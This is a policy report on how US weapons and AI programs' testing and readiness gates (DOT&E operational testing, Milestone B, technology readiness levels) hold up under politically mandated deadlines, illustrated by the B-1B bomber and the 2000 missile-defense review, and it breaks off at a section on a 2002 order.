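# Can Safety Evaluation Gates Survive Mandated Deadlines in Government AI Programs?

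## What is an evaluation gate, and who can waive it?

An evaluation gate is a decision point that a program may pass only when stated evidence exists and a named official accepts it. A drug company must show a regulator its trial results before selling a medicine, and the US military must finish certain tests before buying a major weapon in quantity. Gates take time, so they conflict with delivery dates that political leaders have already promised. This conflict now affects artificial intelligence (AI) because US officials gave a series of federal AI programs fixed dates between 2024 and 2026.

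Much of what anyone knows about evaluation gates under time pressure comes from weapons programs, because AI programs have only a short record under mandated deadlines, so this section starts with weapons. Congress wrote its main testing gates for weapons into law in the 1980s, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has reported on the most expensive weapons every year for more than two decades. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), those weapons often cost far more than planned, arrive years late and do less than their sponsors promised.

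### The parts of a gate

An evaluation gate has five parts. A rule specifies the required evidence, such as a completed test or an independent cost estimate. An evaluator judges the quality of that evidence. A decider, who may be the same person, authorizes the program to proceed. The default is what happens if the evidence is never produced. There is usually also a waiver, which is formal permission to pass without meeting the requirement.

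What happens by default when evidence is missing matters most when time is short. If a program cannot advance without the evidence, its managers have a strong reason to finish the testing. If it can advance anyway, anyone who would rather not test benefits from delay. Waiver rules matter for a similar reason. A gate that only a cabinet officer can waive, in writing and with a letter to Congress, is harder to skip than one that a program manager can waive by email, even if both require the same tests.

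Only Congress can remove the gates it wrote into statute. Agencies created the rest through their own policies and can drop them the same way, sometimes with a single memorandum.

### One weapon, from first approval to full production

Suppose the Army wants 500 armored trucks that can find and shoot down small drones. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) names one official, the milestone decision authority, to approve each new phase of the program.

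At Milestone A, the approving official lets the Army start maturing the technology. Engineers build a trial radar and test whether it can tell a drone from a bird. At Milestone B, the official approves full development of the truck. By then the program must have estimates of the unit cost and the date of initial operational capability (IOC), the declared point at which a first Army unit can use the system. The program therefore records an estimated IOC date well before anyone has tested a finished truck.

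Developmental testing comes next. Contractors and government engineers check whether the truck meets its specification, including whether the radar detects a drone of the stated size at the stated range and whether the gun hits it. At Milestone C the official approves production. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, Congress then gets a brief summary report within 15 days.

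At that point, the Army orders only a limited early batch of the 500 trucks, called low-rate initial production. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the military, this batch is meant to supply production-standard trucks for testing, set up a production line, and allow an orderly increase to the full production rate. For many weapons the batch is about a tenth of the total purchase, so here it might be 50 trucks. For ships and satellites, where a trial batch is impractical, low-rate production means the smallest feasible quantity and rate that preserve the production base.

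Some of those 50 trucks go to an ordinary platoon for operational testing, in which typical users try to do the real job in realistic conditions, such as at night, in mud and with the radio jammed. A truck that passed its developmental tests can still fail here. For example, the radar may detect drones at the range the contract requires, but the crew may find that nobody has a free hand to work it while the truck is moving. Other trucks go to live-fire testing, where testers shoot at them with fuel and ammunition aboard. The Pentagon decides on full-rate production, which means building the remaining 450 trucks, only after all these tests.

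IOC has no fixed place in the sequence, and the Army largely decides what counts. It could mean a company with twelve trucks, trained crews and a stock of spare parts, or four trucks and a contractor's mechanic. The Army may declare it during low-rate production, before operational testing is over. A politician who promises a weapon "by 2028" usually means something like IOC, but the strictest legal gates apply to the decision on full-rate production.

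### The gates that Congress wrote into law

*Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), recounts how the testing laws began. The Army had spent years on the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, an embarrassing failure, and its M16 rifles had jammed in combat and got soldiers killed. In 1983 Congress responded by creating the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), so that lawmakers would have a view of new weapons independent of the services buying them. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the president appoints a civilian without regard to party, and the Senate confirms the choice. The president may remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

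The services' own test organizations run the tests, and the director has no veto over production. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties in March 2026, described the post in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) as "senior advisor" to the secretary. The office also has far fewer people than before a round of cuts in 2025.

Congress made live-fire testing a legal requirement in 1986. No law had required it when James Burton, an Air Force colonel, spent years trying to make the Army fire real antitank weapons at its Bradley fighting vehicle with fuel and ammunition on board. The same provision also banned full production before operational testing, and Congress moved that ban to its own section in 1989.

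Title 10 now contains both testing gates, a rule for Milestone B, and a rule for programs with excessive cost growth.

| Gate | Who may lift it | On what finding | Who is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational test before full-rate production (section 4171) | Nobody; the section has no waiver of the test | None | The defense committees of Congress get the DOT&E report in every case |
| Live-fire test before full-rate production (section 4172) | The secretary of defense; the president, in war or mobilization | Secretary: testing would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical". President: none | Congress gets the secretary's certification and an alternative plan; no notice rule for the president |
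| Milestone B (section 4252) | No waiver since December 2024 | None; the official confirms having considered 15 factors | The defense committees, within 15 days |
| Critical cost breach, or "Nunn-McCurdy" (section 4376) | The secretary of defense | Five written findings | Congress, within 60 days |

On paper, the operational-testing gate in the U.S. Code is the strictest of the four. The secretary may not let a covered program go beyond low-rate production until the initial operational test is complete, and the Pentagon may not make the final decision to do so until the director has reported and the committees have received the report. Several rules protect the evidence. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, before testing starts, and decides how many trucks the Army must buy for it. The contractor's employees may not take part unless they would operate or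 maintain the trucks in a real war. An assessment based only on computer modeling or simulation does not count. Congress must receive the report exactly as the secretary received it, so that no one can soften it first.

However, the ban covers only production. If the Pentagon decides to put a system into operational use, or to release procurement money for it, before the full-rate decision, a clause Congress added in 2006 requires the director to report to Congress "as soon as practicable." The Army could therefore send its first 50 trucks to a war without any operational testing and not violate section 4171, provided it kept to low-rate production.

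The truck does not have to pass, either. The director must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the trucks are effective and suitable for combat. The secretary may order the other 450 even if the director finds them neither effective nor suitable. POGO acknowledges this, citing the serious deficiencies that testers reported in the F-35 fighter, but still argues for the reports because they give voters and taxpayers some view of the decision. That seems right to a degree. The gate ensures that someone independent has assessed the weapon and that Congress knows the result, but the secretary still decides whether to go ahead.

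The U.S. Code allows the secretary to waive live-fire testing, but a manager in a hurry would find the waiver hard to use. The secretary must find that the testing would be both too expensive and impractical. Lateness is not a listed ground, though a lawyer might argue that "impractical" covers it. For a program that began before Milestone B, the secretary must certify the finding to Congress before Milestone B approval, while the truck is still being designed. A manager who runs out of time two years later has missed the chance. The secretary must also explain how the Pentagon will judge the truck's survivability instead. For armored vehicles and similar systems, that can mean firing at components and subassemblies and filling the gaps with analysis and simulation. The president's wartime power has none of these conditions.

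Milestone B used to be a much harder gate. Under the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), the decision authority had to certify, based on a design review, that the program was highly likely to accomplish its mission. The official could waive the certification to meet critical national security objectives but could not delegate that power. After a waiver, the Pentagon's budget documents had to state prominently that the program had not met the requirements, until it met them. Congress rewrote the section in December 2024. Under the current U.S. Code, the official must confirm having considered 15 factors, including whether the technology has worked in a relevant environment (roughly level 6 on the nine-level readiness scale engineers use), whether cost and schedule estimates are reasonable, and whether money is likely to be available.

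Congress removed the waiver at the same time, since there was no longer a fixed requirement to waive. On the natural reading, an official can now approve a truck whose radar has never worked outside a laboratory, as long as the record shows that the official considered this. But the official must still "ensure" that there is enough information to justify full development, and every approval now produces a signed record, which the committees can follow up by requesting the underlying documents. Even so, the 2024 change moved the gate from requiring evidence toward requiring paperwork. Congress made the same change to Milestone A in the same act, replacing a required determination with "factors to be considered".

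The cost-breach rule, named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy, has the harshest default of the four, though it doesn't test whether a weapon works. Under the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code, when a program's unit cost rises past a critical threshold, the secretary must terminate it unless he or she certifies to Congress within 60 days that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do, that the new cost estimates are reasonable, that the program matters more than the programs whose funding will be cut to pay for it, and that its management can control costs. A program that survives normally loses its most recent milestone approval and has to earn a new one before it signs further contracts. The rule affects deadlines only indirectly. A rushed program that has to rebuild faulty trucks may breach the cost threshold and then have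 to regain an approval it had already earned.

### What changed in 2025, and which programs avoid the gates

In November 2025 the secretary of defense ordered a reform meant to get weapons into service faster. According to GAO, the memorandum directed the department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements and make testing more adaptable. A memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so this one directly affects only the gates that exist solely as policy. Thomas Ainsworth, then performing the duties of the Air Force's top space acquisition official, described the reform to a House subcommittee (Ainsworth, 2026, *FY27 Space Budget Hearing*). He spoke of fielding "minimum viable products" and improving them in short cycles, under new portfolio executives with authority to trade requirements against budgets. Those executives are also to set up new approaches to testing and operational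 acceptance. This gives them a role in requirements, budgets and testing, which a gate normally keeps separate.

President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 a month later, on December 18, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The act rewrote the stated objectives of the acquisition system, which, as the law firm Thompson Hine (2026) quotes them, now begin with providing capabilities "expeditiously". It did not change the text of the operational-testing gate. In a June 2026 copy of the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, the amendment history ends in 2021. The Milestone B rule also kept its 2024 form, as the 2026 text in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4252* confirms.

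Congress instead changed the size thresholds that help determine which systems the two testing gates cover. The operational-testing gate covers a "major defense acquisition program" whose weapon is also a "major system". The live-fire gate covers protected vehicles and weapons that are major systems, plus any the secretary chooses to add. According to McCarter & English's *FY2026 NDAA*, Section 1804 of the act raised the threshold for a major system from $115 million to $275 million in research and development, or from $540 million to $1.3 billion in total procurement. The old amounts were in 1990 dollars, so part of the increase may only be inflation. The act also raised the thresholds for major defense acquisition programs, and Holland & Knight (2025), another law firm, expects fewer programs to fall under the stringent requirements as a result. A system that a gate does not cover needs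 no waiver.

The act also created an alternative test and evaluation pathway, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes as meant for new warfighting capabilities. Field's *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (2025) explains that certain software and fast-moving programs may get access to other ways of testing, but access is not guaranteed. The pathway's scope may still change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), to replace one of the provision's references to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the Pentagon's software pathway, which would tie at least part of the provision more closely to software.

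Older routes matter more for now. Since January 2020 the Pentagon has let the services choose among several acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork. Four of them bear on weapons testing. The drone truck in the example took the major capability pathway, which has the full set of milestones. The other three are faster. The middle tier of acquisition, for prototypes and rapid fielding, is exempt from many of those milestones, and there are separate pathways for urgent needs and software. A service that picks one of these three doesn't need a waiver of Milestone B, because its program never reaches it.

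DOT&E staff told auditors for GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the military departments could also use the middle tier to avoid some operational and live-fire testing requirements. They described this as a risk, and GAO did not report how many programs, if any, had done it. DOT&E can put middle tier programs on its oversight list, and has done so for some, but it then relies on its own staff and discretion. Civilian agencies that use AI in decisions affecting people's rights or safety have a separate waiver rule, which the White House budget office wrote.

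### Four ways to meet a fixed date

The Army might instead have 24 months to deliver a smaller first version of the drone truck, with 15 months planned for development and nine for testing. If development runs five months late, it finishes at the end of month 20. With a movable date, the truck would arrive in month 29. Because the date is fixed, only four months remain for nine months of tests. The testers lose the time even though the engineers caused the delay, because testing comes last.

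Extra money could recover some of the five months. If the Army could get more test trucks and a second range, it could run some trials side by side, but not those that depend on one another. The program manager has four options for the time that money cannot recover.

A program can meet a shorter deadline by cutting tests. Suppose the nine-month plan held 36 missions, four a month. Four months leave room for 16. If a truck completes *n* missions without a critical failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95 percent confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. After 36 clean missions, *p* is about 8 percent. After 16, it is about 17 percent, or one mission in six. This treats the missions as independent and alike, which is generous because a hurried tester is likely to drop the awkward ones in snow or heavy jamming. The shorter schedule also removes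 time for repairs. A fault that appears in the third month and takes two months to fix can be retested under a nine-month plan but not under a four-month one. For a program under section 4171, DOT&E has to approve the plan and later state whether the testing was adequate, so Congress would learn of the cut. For a smaller program, the service's own testers may be the only people who know.

**Overlap testing with production.** The Army starts building trucks in month 21, at four a month, and tests them as they come off the line. By the end of month 24 it has 16, on time, with five months of testing still to go. The Army has to refit 28 trucks if testers find a cracked gun mount at the end of month 27. The risk grows with the number of trucks built before the results come in. Pentagon officials call this overlap concurrency, and Section 4171 allows it as long as production stays at the low rate.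 Some overlap is unavoidable because operational testers need production trucks.

A program can meet its deadline by shrinking what initial operational capability (IOC) means. Suppose the plan called for a company of twelve trucks that can stop a swarm of drones, and in month 24 the Army declares IOC with four trucks that can stop one drone at a time. Sometimes this is good engineering. GAO itself recommends that the Pentagon build a minimum viable product first and improve it through repeated testing with users. Ainsworth told Congress about ATLAS, a space surveillance software system whose "Minimum Viable Capability Release" won operational acceptance before a deadline set in the defense act for fiscal 2024. The Army has delivered in stages if the missing part keeps its own requirement, funding and test date, so that the Army must still show in year three that the trucks can stop a swarm.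 If the swarm requirement quietly disappears, the Army has changed what it promised, and the IOC declaration can hide a failure.

Waiving a statutory gate is the hardest option at month 20, because the operational test has no waiver and the time for the live-fire waiver passed at Milestone B. Deferral is easier. The Army can put the trucks into use and let the DOT&E report follow "as soon as practicable", which sets no fixed deadline. For requirements that exist only in the Army's own documents, such as a rule that the truck must start at minus 30 degrees, the Army can grant itself an exception or move the test to a later upgrade.

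A manager can also combine all four steps, and would probably want to. The manager would run the 16 easiest missions by month 24, build 16 trucks in the meantime, declare IOC with four of them, and move the cold-weather tests to the third year. The Army would meet its date, and none of these steps would need a waiver under any of the four provisions in Title 10.

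## Do technology readiness levels work as a gate?

Testers lose time at the end of a program partly because engineers began it with technology that did not yet work. The Pentagon's main tool for catching this early is the technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9 for how thoroughly engineers have proved a technology. A gate based on TRLs would block full development until every important technology had reached a set level. The decision would come years before the deadline, when a delay is still fairly easy to manage.

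### Nine levels, and the step from 6 to 7

NASA devised the scale in the 1970s, and the Air Force Research Laboratory later adapted it for weapons. The table uses the definitions in GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999) and applies them to the radar on the drone truck.

| Level | What engineers have shown | The truck's radar |
| --- | --- | --- |
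| 1 | The basic principle | Papers describe how spinning rotors alter a radar echo |
| 2 | A possible application, on paper | Someone proposes using the effect to tell drones from birds |
| 3 | Separate elements work in analysis and experiments | One circuit picks out the rotor signal |
| 4 | Roughly connected parts work together in a laboratory | Parts on a bench detect a rotor across the room |
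| 5 | A more faithful assembly works in a simulated environment | The assembly copes with artificial clutter |
| 6 | A representative prototype works in a relevant environment | A complete radar finds drones in a realistic test chamber |
| 7 | A prototype close to the planned system works in an operational environment | The radar finds real drones from a moving vehicle |
| 8 | The final system meets its specification in its intended vehicle | The finished truck passes developmental tests |
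| 9 | The final system works under mission conditions | A platoon uses it successfully in operational tests |

GAO calls levels 6 and 7 each a "major step up" from the level below. In its example of an aircraft radio, engineers reach level 6 by building a generic model and showing that it works in a laboratory. They reach level 7 by putting the radio in a case that resembles the final design and flying it on a stand-in for the intended aircraft. A truck-mounted radar can therefore reach level 6 in a laboratory, but level 7 requires a vehicle and a test range. Level 7 is also the first level at which dust, vibration and the truck's electrical noise can spoil the result.

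### GAO's 1999 study

GAO examined 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programs and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. It asked each technology's managers to score, in hindsight, how mature the technology had been when it entered a product. The scores ran from 2 to 9. GAO then compared the scores with what had happened to the products, and could report full results for four products.

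| Product | Levels at launch | Cost growth | Schedule slip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comanche helicopter | 3, 3, 3, 5, 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT, an antitank munition | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8, 8 | None | None |

The Army's BAT munition was supposed to find tanks by their sound. The sensor for this existed only in paper studies when the program began, and the Army did not build a prototype of it until more than six years later.

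The pattern is striking, but the study is weak statistical evidence. The managers already knew how their products had turned out when they scored them. GAO picked the companies because they were good at developing products, and both products that stayed on budget were commercial. GAO also acknowledged that changes in funding and scope, as well as immature technology, had hurt the Comanche. Two weapon programs with more mature technology, a submarine and an amphibious vehicle, had stayed within 15 percent of their estimates, but they were too early in development for this to be conclusive.

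The study is more useful for its account of what a manager can do when a technology falls short. The manager can delay the product until the technology matures, or lower the requirement so that an older technology will do. Hughes delayed its satellite for more than ten years until the solar cells were ready. The Navy used an existing weapon ejection system on its new submarine when the replacement did not mature. If the manager can do neither, GAO wrote, the remaining option is to launch with the immature technology and hope. A mandated date rules out delay, and if the political promise also covers what the system will do, the manager can't lower the requirement either.

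### What the later comparisons show

In GAO's *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006), which covered 52 systems, research and development costs had grown by an average of 34.9 percent in programs that began with immature technology and 4.8 percent in those that began with mature technology. GAO's 2007 review put the figures at 32.3 and 2.6 percent. Only 16 percent of the systems in that review had fully mature technology when development started, so the lower average comes from a small group.

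The link looks weaker in GAO's more formal tests. In 2018 and 2019, GAO compared the records of 15 and then 17 programs in production against eight recommended practices. According to its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2019), programs did significantly better on cost and schedule if they had demonstrated all critical technologies in a relevant environment before starting development. Two other practices had the same association. But when GAO repeated the analysis with 21 programs for its *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020), technology maturity was no longer significantly associated with better results. The significant practices included holding a system-level design review before development. Unit costs fell by 13.1 percent in programs that held one and rose by 33.6 percent in the others. Finishing most design drawings on time and testing an integrated prototype early were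 also associated with smaller delays.

The 2020 result doesn't show that maturity is unimportant, because GAO warned that for many practices too few programs had complied to give a significant result either way. Some of the significant results could also be due to chance. GAO used a 90 percent confidence level and checked eight practices against two outcomes. That makes up to 16 comparisons, so one or two would look significant by chance alone. GAO found five, more than chance would usually produce, but the samples are small.

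A bigger difficulty is that ambitious programs tend to start with immature technology and would probably overrun anyway. A program that buys a slightly better truck starts with mature parts, and its cost is easy to estimate. Some of the gap between 34.9 and 4.8 percent must come from this difference, so we can't tell from these figures how much a strict gate would have saved. I still expect at least part of the effect to be real, because the BAT and Comanche cases show how immature technology can cause overruns. Engineers were still inventing components that other engineers needed to design around.

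### Level 6 in the law

In 1999 GAO recommended that key technologies reach the equivalent of level 7 before the Pentagon committed to developing and producing a weapon, and the Pentagon agreed. The Air Force Research Laboratory likewise treated anything below level 7 as high risk at that point. Congress set a lower standard in 2006, when it began to require the official at Milestone B to certify that engineers had demonstrated the program's technology in a relevant environment, which is the wording of level 6. A demonstration in a good laboratory could satisfy that rule. In December 2024 Congress reduced the certification to a list of factors to consider.

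Officials could waive the certification, but programs could also avoid a bad score through the choice of which technologies to rate. Only "critical" technologies get a level, meaning those that are new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs to meet its requirements. The program office draws up the list. Of 13 programs on the Pentagon's faster middle-tier pathway that GAO reviewed in 2020, two reported no critical technologies and three had not yet identified any. One of the two with none was largely a software effort, so an AI program could plausibly enter the pathway without any readiness score. Of the eight programs with a list, seven had at least one technology that they had not fully tested in an operational environment, and four had at least one that had not got beyond laboratory study. More recently, GAO reported that almost half of middle-tier programs had entered the pathway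 with immature technologies.

Programs on the traditional pathway have not been much stricter. One future program in the 2020 review listed 14 critical technologies and expected only one to be fully mature when development began. According to GAO's *Army Modernization* (2019), the Army intended to move new technologies into weapon systems before testing them in a realistic environment, two decades after the Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to test them first.

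### Objections to the scale, and some replies

Technology readiness levels are an ordinal scale, so they rank technologies without measuring the distance between levels. The submarine program's new periscope went from level 5 in 1991 to level 9 by 1993. The Comanche's integrated avionics started at level 3 and had not passed level 5 about ten years later. A manager with a fixed date most needs to know how much longer a technology will take, but can't tell from a radar's level 5 rating whether it needs two more years or ten.

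Averages of an ordinal scale are also meaningless. If the truck's gun and chassis are at level 9 and its radar is at level 3, the average is 7, but the truck can't find a drone. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a system the level of its lowest part, which here is 3. That rule is safer, and it depends only on the order of the levels.

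Rating a system by its least mature part can still overstate its readiness, because parts that work separately may fail together. The Comanche's contractor struggled to get several avionics modules to run at the same time within the size and weight limits. Levels 7 to 9 partly address this problem because they require a prototype of the whole system or the finished system itself. But Congress set the threshold at level 6, which can be met with only a subsystem.

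Program offices often score their own technologies, and even GAO's annual statistics rely heavily on questionnaires that those offices fill in. A manager who admits that a technology needs another year may put the program's funding at risk. Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2017 by requiring independent technical risk assessments. The act for fiscal 2020 made the secretary of defense responsible for "conducting or approving" them, and "approving" leaves room for a military service to assess its own program. GAO published a guide to readiness assessments in February 2020, which helps outsiders spot a poor assessment but doesn't require anyone to act on it.

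Independent scores matter only if someone can refuse a technology because of them. Ford's Jaguar team rejected a night vision system as too expensive, although it had reached readiness level 8. The Pentagon told GAO that its program managers could already reject immature technology. GAO disagreed because it had found that managers had no power to trade away requirements.

GAO never meant the levels as absolute rules, and its 1999 report allows a lower level when a program has a generous schedule and budget. A program with a mandated date lacks the generous schedule that would justify this exception.

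### What a level means for a learning system

The scale assumes that a technology keeps working once it has been proven. That is reasonable for a radar antenna, but a machine-learning model gets its behavior from data, and the data change with place and season. Lavin and colleagues describe a NASA project that uses a model to find meteors in night-sky video. Fireflies and other insects caused false detections at its stations in Australia and New Zealand. A readiness level for such a model has to come with a description of where the model was tested.

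According to *RAIL* (2026), a paper on scoring AI readiness automatically, defense experts in an earlier interview study judged the classical scale ineffective for AI. The study's alternative adds minimum thresholds for areas such as data, governance and the readiness of the people involved, and some commercial systems at level 9 on the old scale scored as low as 1 on the new one. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarizes seven other scales, and a program office allowed to choose its scale could pick the most lenient.

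The machine-learning version by Lavin and colleagues has ten levels, starting at 0 for mathematical groundwork. Levels 1 to 3 cover research and prototype code. Level 4 requires a proof of concept on real data, level 5 marks the handover from researchers to product teams, and level 6 requires code fit for users. At level 7 engineers connect the model to existing systems and define a "golden dataset", a fixed set of test cases for comparing successive models. At level 8 they may run the model in shadow mode, where it receives live data but nobody acts on its output, before deciding whether to deploy it. Level 9 is deployment with continuous monitoring. A project must pass a panel review at each level, and the panel's membership changes from fellow researchers to a full range of stakeholders. The levels do not correspond to the Pentagon's, since level 7 here means integration and does not by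 itself require a field trial.

The most important difference is that a project can move down. Lavin and colleagues call this a switchback, and a project that takes one must meet the requirements of the intervening levels again. Any change to a component of a deployed system sends it back to level 7 or earlier. The evidence for the framework comes from projects its creators took part in, with no comparison group. It shows that teams can work this way, but not that this makes their systems safer.

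Suppose the truck uses a model to tell drones from birds. The model has reached level 7 on both scales and completed 36 field missions without a critical failure. By the formula used earlier, its failure rate is probably below 8 percent. Then the supplier replaces it with a new version.

The Army can reuse its requirements, golden dataset and test scripts for the new version, along with its checks on incoming radar data if the format has not changed. The old scores and the list of known weak spots no longer apply. A matching score on the golden dataset would be limited evidence that the two versions behave alike, because their errors may fall on different tracks. If each classifies 1,960 of 2,000 recorded tracks correctly, they could still disagree on as many as 80.

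The 36 missions carry over only as far as the two versions behave alike. Let *q* be the share of missions on which their outputs would differ. The new version can fail only on a mission where the old one would have failed too, or where the two differ, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + *q*

The Army can estimate *q* by replaying recorded missions through both versions. If it replays 300 and finds no difference, *q* is probably below 1 percent, and the new version's failure rate is below about 9 percent. Each of the two estimates holds with 95 percent confidence, so their sum holds with at least 90 percent. If 60 of the 300 differ, *q* is around 20 percent and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to roughly 28 percent. Many of those differences may be improvements, but the Army can't tell which from the old missions. The calculation assumes that the recordings resemble future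 missions and that the software always gives the same output for the same input.

Most of a field trial's results can still apply after a minor update, but very few apply to a new model trained from scratch, which must be tested on its own missions. If a supplier releases a new model every three months, and integration and field trials take four, the newest model never has a completed trial. The Army can keep the version it has tested and fall behind, or install each new model and continue to quote a readiness level based on an earlier model's trials.

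## What happened to testing when a president fixed the date?

In the 1980s, Air Force testers flew the B-1B bomber with one version of its electronics while the factory built another and installed it in aircraft for operational crews. Production had to continue because President Reagan had promised the bomber for 1986. Two decades later, President George W. Bush ordered a missile defense system fielded by 2004. The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency built interceptors and put them in silos before it had flown a complete interceptor of the same design.

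### The B-1B bomber

President Carter canceled the B-1A bomber, the predecessor of the B-1B, in 1977. In July 1980 Congress told the Pentagon to develop a new bomber and have it in service by 1987, and in October 1981 Reagan announced that the Air Force would buy 100 B-1Bs. Pentagon officials thought the risks were low, according to GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1989). They expected about 80 percent of the airframe to match the B-1A prototype, which had flown almost 1,900 hours in tests. In January 1982 Reagan certified to Congress that the bomber would reach initial operational capability (IOC) in 1986 and that the baseline program would cost no more than $20.5 billion in 1981 dollars.

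*The B-1B Aircraft Program* (Conahan, 1987), GAO testimony to Congress, explained what initial operational capability (IOC) meant. Strategic Air Command, which flew the country's nuclear bombers, had to have its fifteenth B-1B by October 1, 1986, and enough support to keep the aircraft on nuclear alert and flying day to day. The definition did not require the Air Force to show in tests that a B-1B could get through Soviet air defenses.

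Air Force rules generally called for development, production, testing and deployment to follow one another. Five years was too short for this, so the Air Force overlapped them and signed some development and production contracts on the same day. It did so in May 1982 for the ALQ-161A, the defensive electronics that were supposed to detect and jam enemy radars. The manufacturer, AIL, had worked on an earlier version since 1974 but had little experience with large-scale production.

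Whenever a batch was due, AIL paused design work to build its latest version, then resumed designing until the next batch. As a result, early aircraft carried different versions of the same component, which performed differently and were harder to maintain. Testers sometimes flew with parts whose design was already obsolete, so the Air Force could learn little from those flights about the bombers it had. In August 1986 the Air Force froze the design so it could test one version thoroughly. It planned to start that test in March 1987, five months after the IOC date.

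The Air Force declared the B-1B operational on time, in September 1986. That same month, its test center reported that the bomber would have limited effectiveness in navigation, low-level flight, handling and defense, and that most of the testing had not yet been done.

Many aircraft shake as they approach a stall, but the B-1B gives its pilots little natural warning, so the Air Force kept it well inside its limits until engineers could improve the flight controls. When following the terrain at low level, it could weigh no more than 280,000 pounds in training or 320,000 pounds in wartime. Strategic Air Command would otherwise have flown it at 420,000 pounds or more, so crews would have had to leave fuel or weapons behind. The terrain-following radar reacted to ground contours that did not exist, and the bomber's attack and defense electronics interfered with each other. GAO reported that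 the Air Force had wanted an on-board test system that gave no more than five false alarms per flight, but Conahan found that it still gave around 80 after improvements. In one two-week period, 14 of the 25 bombers at the first base were out of action at some point, and mechanics stripped four of them for parts to get ten flying again.

Testing now had to continue until February 1989, 32 months longer than planned and eight months after the last bomber was due in the field. Even that schedule was optimistic, because it assumed the Air Force would fly 75 percent of its scheduled tests when it had flown 62 percent so far, and it left no time for retests.

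The B-1B's defensive electronics never met the contract's specifications. In 1987 the Air Force planned a series of upgrades to correct this, the last of which would cost about $400 million. But tests in the spring of 1988 revealed a basic design flaw in the part that identifies enemy radar signals, which new software could not fix. The Air Force accepted its hundredth and last B-1B that April, while the tests were under way. By December the program office estimated that correcting the system as far as the design allowed would cost about $1 billion.

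GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1991) reported that the Air Force had lowered the specifications for the electronics and still had not shown that the electronics met them. GAO's *Strategic Bombers* (1992) said the planned upgrade offered only limited gains in survivability over the equipment already on the aircraft. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave the most favorable assessment, saying that the electronics would never perform as hoped but worked well enough to use after several software updates.

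The president had certified a date and a price for the bomber, but nobody had certified its performance. The bomber fell short on performance, though the Air Force met the date and its program office still expected in early 1987 to finish the baseline program for $20.4 billion, just under the cap.

Conahan mentioned possible causes besides the deadline, including the cost cap, the Air Force's decision to integrate the aircraft itself, and the absence of some of the usual milestone reviews. But he called the overlap between development and production a major contributor to all the problems. AIL had been working on the electronics for eight years before the 1982 contracts, so extra time might not have produced a better design, but it would probably have exposed the flaw before the Air Force had installed the electronics in 100 bombers.

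No statute barred full production of the B-1B before operational testing, because Congress didn't ban the practice until 1986, when the bomber was already well into production. That ban had been law for 16 years by the time of Bush's order.

### The 2000 readiness review

Ground-based Midcourse Defense is meant to protect the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. Satellites detect a launch, radars track the missile, and a rocket based in Alaska or California carries a "kill vehicle" into space. The kill vehicle has to pick out the warhead from any debris and decoys. It has no explosive, so it must hit the warhead directly, at a closing speed of about 10 kilometers per second.

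Under President Clinton the program was called National Missile Defense, and the Pentagon hoped to have it working by 2005. In 1998 a panel led by retired general Larry Welch had warned that the Pentagon's missile defense test programs were a "rush to failure". In early 2000 Philip Coyle, who headed DOT&E, said the program was under undue pressure and driven by "schedule" rather than "event" (Boese, *Missile Defense Program Under Excessive Pressure, Pentagon Report Says*). In June 2000 Welch's panel called the 2005 date high risk but saw "no technical reason" to change it, the Arms Control Association reported.

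The Pentagon had approved seven criteria for a readiness review that summer. Three concerned how well the system worked. One required two successful intercepts, including at least one with all the system's parts working together. To protect the 2005 date, the Pentagon had relaxed this requirement so that one intercept would be enough to award construction contracts, though not to start building.

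Coyle's office submitted its assessment in August 2000, and the text appears in the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology* (2001). The program had hit its target once in three attempts, and that hit was not in a test of the whole system. The simulations meant to show whether it could defend all 50 states were late or too immature to trust. The only decoy in each flight test was a large balloon that looked nothing like a warhead. The schedule was slipping by 20 months every three years, yet the plans for construction and production had not moved. Coyle's office concluded that the results justified more development but not deployment, and it made 50 recommendations for better testing.

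On September 1 Clinton decided against deployment for the time being, saying he lacked "enough confidence in the technology" and in how well the whole system would work in practice. The gate had worked more or less as designed. The Pentagon had set the criteria beforehand, an independent office had judged the evidence, and the default was not to build.

Clinton also gave up little by waiting. The Arms Control Association reported that he said leaving the decision to the next president would not significantly affect the fielding date, since the program was already late. The Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's Failed Missile Defense Policy* called the delay a failure of political will and noted that Clinton had signed a 1999 act committing the country to deploy a defense "as soon as is technologically possible". That wording sets no date and leaves a president free to judge what is possible.

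Congress had almost no part in the decision. The Pentagon withheld the DOT&E report from lawmakers for more than eight months, until May 2001. If Clinton had wanted to deploy, lawmakers would have had to argue against him without the report.

### The order of December 2002

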